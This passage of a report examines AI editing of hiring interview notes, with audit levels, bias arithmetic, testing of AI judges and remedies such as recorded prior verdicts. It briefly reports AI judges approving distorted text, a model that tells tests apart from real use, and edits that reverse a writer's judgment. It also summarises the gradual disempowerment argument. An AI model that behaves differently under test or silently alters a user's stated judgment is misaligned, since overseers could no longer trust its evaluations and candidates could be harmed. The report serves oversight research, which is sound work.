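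| 2. Audit | The AI gives a score, recommendation or verdict; or more than 5% of sampled edits change a point that could affect the decision; or managers catch fewer than half of planted errors | Runs a trial with raw, edited and repeat panels, and compares the effect on different groups |
| 3. Treat as a decision system | The whole range for excess disagreement lies above 2 points, or the edits make outcomes worse for one group | Tells candidates about the AI, explains its role, offers a new decision from the original evidence, and gives a named manager the power to switch it off |

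Suppose the employer's assistant only polishes notes, so it starts at Level 1. Raters compare 200 polished notes with the originals and find that 24 (12%) lost or changed a point that could affect the decision. The assistant moves to Level 2, and the employer runs the 1,000-file trial.

The excess disagreement is 7 points, with a range of about 4 to 10. The whole range is above 2, so the assistant moves to Level 3, although it never scored or recommended anyone. The average shift of 1 point would not have caused concern.

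With the same results for the monthly training course, the employer might reasonably have set the limit at 5 points. Part of the range is below 5, so the assistant would stay at Level 2.

An employer could avoid Level 3 by running a small trial. With only 200 files, the same 7-point excess would have a range of about 0 to 14, which isn't entirely above 2. To close this loophole, the scheme should let a tool move down a level only if the whole range is below the limit. Even if the measured excess were zero, the employer would then need about 2,000 files to bring the top of the range down to 2 points. Most employers would find it cheaper to give panels the rough notes instead.

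### Random shifts and shifts against one group

Suppose 8,000 people from group A and 2,000 from group B apply to a company, and 30% of each group would pass based on the unedited notes. Edits change the outcome for 100 people, or 1% of all applicants. The changes might be random, with 50 people gaining a pass and 50 losing one across both groups, or all 100 might be people in group B who lose a pass.

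| Notes | Group A passes | Group B passes | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Edited, random changes | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Edited, all changes against group B | 30% | 25% | 29% |

If the changes are random, the employer has a reliability problem. It can attach the raw notes, add a second reader for close cases, and perhaps accept the remaining changes if the edits also make badly written notes easier to understand. If every change goes against group B, the employer should stop using the edits, reconsider the group's rejected applications using the raw notes, and tell the developer.

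The four-fifths test, which Bommasani and colleagues used to find racial disparities, would miss this, because group B still passes 83% as often as group A.

The two kinds of shift also affect people differently when they apply elsewhere. Someone who is unlucky with one random edit may be lucky with the next, but if the edits lean against group B at every company, its members face the same disadvantage each time. For an applicant with a 30% chance of success at each of ten companies, the risk of ten rejections is 2.8% if the decisions are otherwise independent. Lowering the chance to 25% roughly doubles that risk, to 5.6%. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites research in which employers called back Black applicants slightly less often than white ones overall, but differed greatly from one another. If all of them used similar models, applicants would have fewer places to escape the bias.

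If the lean were smaller and group B's pass rate fell only from 30% to 29%, 20 fewer people would pass, and the employer would have the same reasons to act. But the employer would need tens of thousands of applicants per group to detect the fall, so the developer is better placed to find it.

### What AI developers can test

A developer can run thousands of sample notes through its model and record how often an edit reverses, strengthens or weakens the writer's judgment. People can't read that many results, so an AI usually has to score them, and the developer has to test that AI too.

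*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested four AI judges on 80 passages, each with one claim changed, for example from "often" to "always". The judges had to decide whether the meaning had survived. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 altered passages when the rest of the passage was untouched, and 60 of 77 when another model had also reworded the text around the altered sentence. It sometimes mentioned the change and approved the passage anyway, once describing a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

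Giving the judges a short checklist of changes to look for, in certainty, frequency and scope, cut DeepSeek's wrong approvals to 1 of 78. Google's Gemma still wrongly approved 19 of 80. The study included no faithful full rewrites, so it can't show how many good edits the checklist would reject.

Human raters can help set the standard. *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026), a paper about a small Microsoft model, describes asking people where acceptable variation ends and distortion begins, then adjusting an AI judge to match their answers.

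A developer can check for consistency across groups by adapting a method that researchers used on résumé and care summaries, which is to swap names and genders and compare the results. This would cost far less than a hiring trial and would reveal differences in the text, but it wouldn't show whether those differences change anyone's outcome.

Developers need to repeat these tests after every update, because users may not notice a change. In *What's the Difference?* (2025), 50 people compared two groups of AI-written texts and had trouble telling a systematic difference from random variation. They did better when software pointed out a pattern in the wording.

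Laboratories already publish some comparisons between versions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to discourage or dismiss the user. These results concern how the model treats its user. An employer also needs to know whether the model preserves the user's judgment of somebody else, which laboratories don't seem to report routinely. The card also reports that the model's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on the model's behavior, but the finding is still a reason to include real notes in the tests, with their writers' permission.

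### When users hand over their judgment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for signs that people were giving up their own judgment. Another Claude model rated each relevant conversation for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, adopt a value judgment that wasn't really theirs, or act against their own values.

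The last risk includes badly edited text. In the researchers' example, someone who wants to protect a forest is short of time and asks an AI to draft a public comment. The comment misstates their position, although their beliefs and values haven't changed. Anthropic's summary of the study describes a job seeker who sends an AI-drafted cover letter unchanged, even though it stresses qualifications they aren't sure of and leaves out what really motivates them.

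Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In 0.018% of all conversations, the user showed signs of having acted against their values. Some users had sent an AI-drafted message to a partner or relative and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

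These figures can't show how often professionals hand over decisions. The researchers saw one conversation at a time and could detect regret only if the user came back and expressed it. A manager who pastes polished notes into a hiring system and closes the chat would leave no sign of any later regret.

The study also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of giving up their judgment, but rated conversations much lower when they had acted against their values. So a developer that relies on ratings may get a warning only after the harm, if at all. A model that Anthropic uses to score replies during training didn't reliably discourage handing over judgment either. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the share that encouraged users to do so barely changed.

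### Do small transfers add up?

Two of that study's authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known argument that small losses of influence accumulate. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought. As AI replaces that work, institutions can drift away from what people want even if no AI seeks power. Organizations that insist on close human oversight risk losing to faster rivals. Politicians might still pass laws but rely on AI for advice on what to pass, how to word it and what existing law means.

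If this is right, a limit for each tool isn't enough. An employer could use one AI to write job advertisements, one to summarize applications and one to polish notes, each just below its limit. The noise baseline could also stop showing what people would decide without AI, because after ten years the people on the raw panel might have learned to judge candidates from AI-written notes. Keeping a small random share of cases free of AI would preserve the comparison. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI mainly makes, but they list the point at which human influence becomes "critically compromised" as an open question.

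In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this argument includes only forces that reinforce one another and leaves out how people react. People interpret new technology, organize against it and sometimes reverse its course. The campaign against the Home Office's asylum summaries and the dispute over Colorado's law are examples of such resistance.

But people can resist only what they notice, and a rejected candidate may never learn that an AI edited the notes. Polishing may therefore be among the forms of influence least likely to provoke the reaction Jedlička expects, unless employers keep the originals and disclose the edits. There is also little direct evidence on long-term use. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in depth, partly because realistic evidence about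 cumulative use was scarce.

### Remedies and what they cost

Warnings did little in the co-writing experiments, so an employer needs to change how people work. It can start by asking managers to record a verdict before they open the AI. This takes seconds and preserves a baseline for later tests, but gives only partial protection. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimates before seeing an AI's. On average, they still moved their estimates about halfway toward the AI's, and they relied on it more under time pressure. Some of those changes may have been improvements.

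Seeing other evidence before the AI's answer probably helps. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated a quantity after reading background information, with a suggested number placed either before or after it. Their estimates ended up 51% of the way from the suggested number to the true value when they saw the number first, and 68% of the way when they saw it last.

The order of texts also seems to matter. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read an AI summary and user reviews before rating a product. The summary influenced them more when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. A hiring panel should therefore read the rough notes before the polished ones. Reading the original first takes a minute or two for a page of notes, but it takes over an hour for an asylum transcript, which would defeat much of the purpose of a summary. Providing a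 link to the original is quicker, but the recruiters who had links to interview transcripts typically didn't use them.

Tracked changes let the manager see what the AI did, but ordinary ones mark every altered word, so the manager can miss that a doubt was removed among dozens of harmless corrections. According to *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), matching whole phrases shows more clearly what the edit added, dropped or replaced. Grouping small changes into meaningful ones is hard to automate. In *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units* (2026), general-purpose LLMs did no better than a simple rule that grouped nearby changes. Kaliutau recommends placing the original phrase next to the edited sentence. No one seems to have directly tested whether any of these displays helps managers catch a changed verdict.

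Showing the edits to the panel may also make managers reluctant to use AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on an AI's recommendations when an HR evaluator could see how much they relied on them. The drop was equivalent to rejecting about one in seven of the recommendations they would otherwise have accepted, some of which were presumably good.

Telling the AI to correct only grammar isn't a reliable safeguard. Abdulhai and colleagues found that Claude Haiku distorted meaning least of the three models they tested, but Haiku's grammar edit still reversed a student's weighing of pros and cons. A tool that underlines errors and requires the writer to approve each correction is safer, because it can't rewrite a whole paragraph at once. But it gives less help to managers who write unclearly, and their candidates may lose out.

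A blind second decision, like the one in the asylum audit, protects candidates even when nobody knows what the AI changed. If each decision takes 30 minutes, checking 1,000 files would take 500 hours, and checking a random tenth of them would take 50. Many disagreements will be ordinary variation in judgment, so the second person's answer shouldn't automatically replace the first. A third person should settle disagreements using the full file.

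### When human review makes decisions worse

Adding a human can also do harm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that when bail judges overrode an algorithm, 90% of them made less accurate decisions than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. *Man and Machine* describes one likely mistake. Underperforming judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address barely predicted misconduct. Lee and colleagues cite research from Kentucky showing that when judges departed from a recommended default, they treated Black defendants more harshly than comparable white ones.

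Other reviewers have improved on the algorithm's decisions. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that workers who used an algorithm produced smaller disparities by race, gender and income in who was investigated than the algorithm would have alone. In the bail study, 10% of the judges were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues found signs that these judges made better use of relevant information the algorithm didn't have, and overreacted less to striking events.

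For interview notes, the manager has that information because she met the candidate. A senior colleague who approves the polished version without it would add delay and a second signature, but would be no more likely than the panel to notice that a doubt is missing. The employer should ask the manager to check the polished verdict against the one she recorded earlier, and should keep planting errors to test whether she does.
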